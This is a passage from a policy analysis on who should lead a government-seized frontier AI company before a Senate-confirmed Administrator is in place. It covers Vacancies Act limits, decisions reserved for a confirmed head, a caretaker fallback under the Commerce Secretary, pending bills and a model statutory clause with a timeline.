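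None of the four clauses ended interim service on a fixed date, but Congress set one elsewhere in the Dodd-Frank Act. The director of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which the Act was closing, kept that office's powers for 90 days after they moved to other regulators, according to the U.S. Code. A fixed date is easier to set for an agency that is closing than for a new one, which still needs a leader when the date arrives.

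A limit of 180 days would satisfy even Judge Thapar's six-month test for acting service, but it would be tight. The average confirmation time reported in February 2026 was 157 days, so the President would have to nominate someone within about three weeks.

Congress could add a deadline for nominating an Administrator, such as 45 days. A court would be unlikely to order a President to nominate anyone, so the statute should reduce the acting Administrator's powers if the deadline passes. The deadline might lead the President to rush the choice. Obama took a year to nominate Cordray to head the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and in 1978 the Justice Department blamed some late nominations at the Department of Energy on the difficulty of finding suitable candidates.

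The statute could also give the Senate committee 60 days to consider the nominee and require a floor vote within the next 30. Senators would have to accept or reject the person on the record instead of letting the nomination lapse, but they would have less time to investigate someone who would control a frontier AI developer. The Senate could also set the timetable aside, because the Constitution lets each chamber make its own rules.

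Further nominations should not extend the time an interim leader can serve, although they can under the Vacancies Act. A flat limit would penalise a President whose first nominee withdraws for personal reasons, which is acceptable only if the company can run safely after the deadline.

### Which decisions should wait for a confirmed Administrator

The Dodd-Frank Act divided the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's powers by their legal origin, which made little practical sense. A takeover statute should instead bar acting officials from making irreversible decisions. For example, an acting Administrator could offer a new model through the company's servers, but only a Senate-confirmed Administrator should be able to publish its weights.

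The statute should say that only the Administrator may make these decisions and that no one may delegate them. The decisions would then count as exclusive duties under either reading that courts have adopted. A House bill described in PolicyRisk's *Ensuring Accountability in Agency Rulemaking Act* would protect rulemaking in a similar way by requiring senior appointees to personally initiate or sign most agency rules, with a narrow exemption for public safety.

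Reserving decisions for a Senate-confirmed head gives the Senate power over the company even if it never votes. Senators who wanted the weights to stay secret could leave the office empty, much as opponents of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could protect payday lenders by leaving it without a director. That is reasonable for publishing the weights, because waiting does little harm compared with a mistake. It would be bad for security repairs, so the list of reserved decisions should be short.

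Congress should also bar the acting Administrator from giving one person all or most of the agency's powers. Otherwise an official whose time had run out could keep using those powers under a new title. Each delegation should be in writing and name the power and the person receiving it, which would prevent a repeat of the undocumented arrangement with Warren. Officials might find this slow in an emergency. Lawyers would argue about what "most" means, so the list of reserved decisions is the more dependable safeguard.

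### If the deadline passes with no confirmed Administrator

Under the Vacancies Act, the Frontier AI Administration could end up with nobody able to make the Administrator's reserved decisions, which could be more dangerous than leaving an unconfirmed person in charge. If thieves copy the weights of an unreleased model, or engineers discover that a public model helps users make a biological weapon, someone has to be able to take servers offline that night. If no official has that power, the engineers must wait or act without authority.

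Letting the acting Administrator stay would avoid this danger but make the time limit meaningless. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Independent Acting IGs Act of 2025* (2025) would have appeals court judges appoint certain acting inspectors general, but this would not work for an Administrator who answers only to the President, because the Constitution lets courts appoint only inferior officers.

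The statute could also return the company to its former owners if the deadline passed. That would give the President a strong reason to nominate someone acceptable, but the former owners would have just as much reason to lobby senators to delay. Senators could then end the takeover by doing nothing, and the former owners might suddenly get back models that the government had seized because it thought them too dangerous for private hands.

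A better answer is to keep someone in charge with fewer powers. The statute could make the Secretary of Commerce a caretaker who may secure the weights, pay the bills, keep existing models running, repair dangerous faults and shut down any model, but may not release new models or begin ordinary training runs. The constitutional objection to an acting official serving for a long time would be much weaker, because the Senate has confirmed the Secretary and the Commerce Department already tests AI models.

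This arrangement also has serious drawbacks. Competitors would keep training while the company's models stopped improving, and if METR's trend held, the length of task competitors' models could handle would roughly triple in six months. Researchers might leave. The Secretary would also have to decide whether a proposed training run was a repair or an improvement, even though many runs would be both.

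An acting Administrator might also rush out new models in the final weeks before the deadline. Reserving publication of the weights limits the harm, because a later head could still withdraw any model released through the company's own servers.

A caretaker is still the best of these options. The company would lose some of its lead through delay, but someone would always have the power to stop a dangerous model.

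### Proposals to change the Vacancies Act

Congress could instead amend the Vacancies Act for the whole government. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Updating the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* says that Congress has not revisited the rules on acting officials since 1998, though it has since added special ones for inspectors general.

The broadest proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Accountability for Acting Officials Act* (2021), which Representative Katie Porter sponsored. It would:

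- cut the first period of acting service from 210 days to 120 for the heads of major agencies
- require most first assistants to have held the job for at least 30 days before the vacancy, and senior employees to have worked in the agency for a year
- confirm that the Act applies after a firing
- make an agency's own succession law exclusive if that law is mandatory
- require acting officials to testify to House and Senate committees every 60 days

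The idea was still before Congress in 2026. On 14 May, Representative Jamie Raskin introduced H.R. 8831, the Protecting Our Democracy Act, a wider bill with a title called "Accountability for Acting Officials" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A Senate bill, S. 2838, has a title with the same name.

Porter's version would help more in Example A than in Example B. It would stop the Commerce Department from making someone first assistant a minute before the Under Secretary resigned. But it does not specify whether the Act covers an office that no one has held. Porter's 120-day limit applies only to Cabinet posts and agencies on an existing statutory list, so it would not cover a new standalone agency unless Congress added that agency to the list.

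The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, supports the Porter bill. The group's *Amend the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* also proposes letting more nominees serve as acting officials while the Senate considers them, which would partly undo *NLRB v. SW General*. That change would be risky under the current Act, because a President could install a nominee and then benefit from the Senate's delay. It would be less risky under a transitional clause with a flat time limit, and letting the nominee serve would spare the company a change of leader.

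Another bill, H.R. 7483, would ban certain top officials, and people acting in those posts, from holding a second federal position. Congress.wiki's *Dual Hatting Limitation Act of 2026* (2026) reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari introduced it on 11 February and that it has not advanced since. An AI company would benefit from a full-time head, but such a ban would also rule out the Secretary of Commerce as an emergency fallback.

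Any of these bills that does not pass by 3 January 2027 will expire with the current Congress and have to be reintroduced. A takeover on 1 March would almost certainly happen under the existing Act, so Congress should put the rules it wants into the takeover statute.

### A model clause

1. The President may designate an acting Administrator to serve until the first Administrator takes office. The person must hold a Senate-confirmed office, or be a senior employee of the Commerce, Energy or Defense Department with at least 90 days' service in the past year. The person must work full-time for the Administration and have no financial interest in an AI developer.
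2. If no designation is in force, the Secretary of Commerce serves as acting Administrator. In this clause "the Secretary" includes anyone lawfully acting as Secretary.
3. The President must nominate an Administrator within 45 days. After that, the acting Administrator has only caretaker powers until a nomination reaches the Senate. The acting Administrator may be the nominee.
4. The Senate committee has 60 days to consider a nominee. The Senate must vote within the next 30 days.
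5. Acting service ends after 180 days. A new nomination or a new acting Administrator does not extend the limit.
6. Only an Administrator, and never an acting one, may publish model weights, give them to anyone outside the federal government, or sell the company. No one may delegate these decisions. If anyone else makes one, it has no legal force and no one may ratify it.
7. The acting Administrator may delegate other powers to named people in writing, but may not give one person all or most of them.
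8. If there is no Administrator after 180 days, the Secretary runs the company with caretaker powers and reports to Congress every 30 days. A caretaker may protect the weights, pay staff and suppliers, keep existing models running, repair dangerous faults and shut down any model. A caretaker may not release a new model or start a training run except to make such a repair.
9. This clause applies instead of the Vacancies Act until the first Administrator takes office. The Vacancies Act applies to later vacancies.

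In Example B, the clause would produce these dates if the President used all the time allowed.

| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 1 | The President designates an acting Administrator, or the Secretary of Commerce takes over automatically |
| 14 April | 45 | Last day to nominate an Administrator without losing powers |
| 13 June | 105 | The committee's 60 days end |
| 13 July | 135 | Last day for the Senate to vote |
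| 27 August | 180 | Last day of acting service |
| 28 August | 181 | The Secretary becomes caretaker if there is still no Administrator |

If the Senate confirms the nominee on 13 July, an Administrator with full powers can take over more than six weeks before the limit.

If the Senate rejects the nominee that day, the acting Administrator can still serve until 27 August. If the President nominates someone else on 27 July, the Senate has until 25 October to vote, so the company could spend up to about two months under the caretaker. If thieves copied its weights on 10 September, the Secretary could lock down the servers immediately. If the Secretary had resigned the day before, the Deputy Secretary of Commerce could give the order as acting Secretary.

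If the President nominates nobody, then on 15 April the acting Administrator loses the power to release new models. A nomination on 1 June would restore that power, but only until 27 August. If the President still refused to nominate anyone, the Secretary would take over the next day. The Secretary could keep the company safe and solvent, but could not publish its weights or train its next model.
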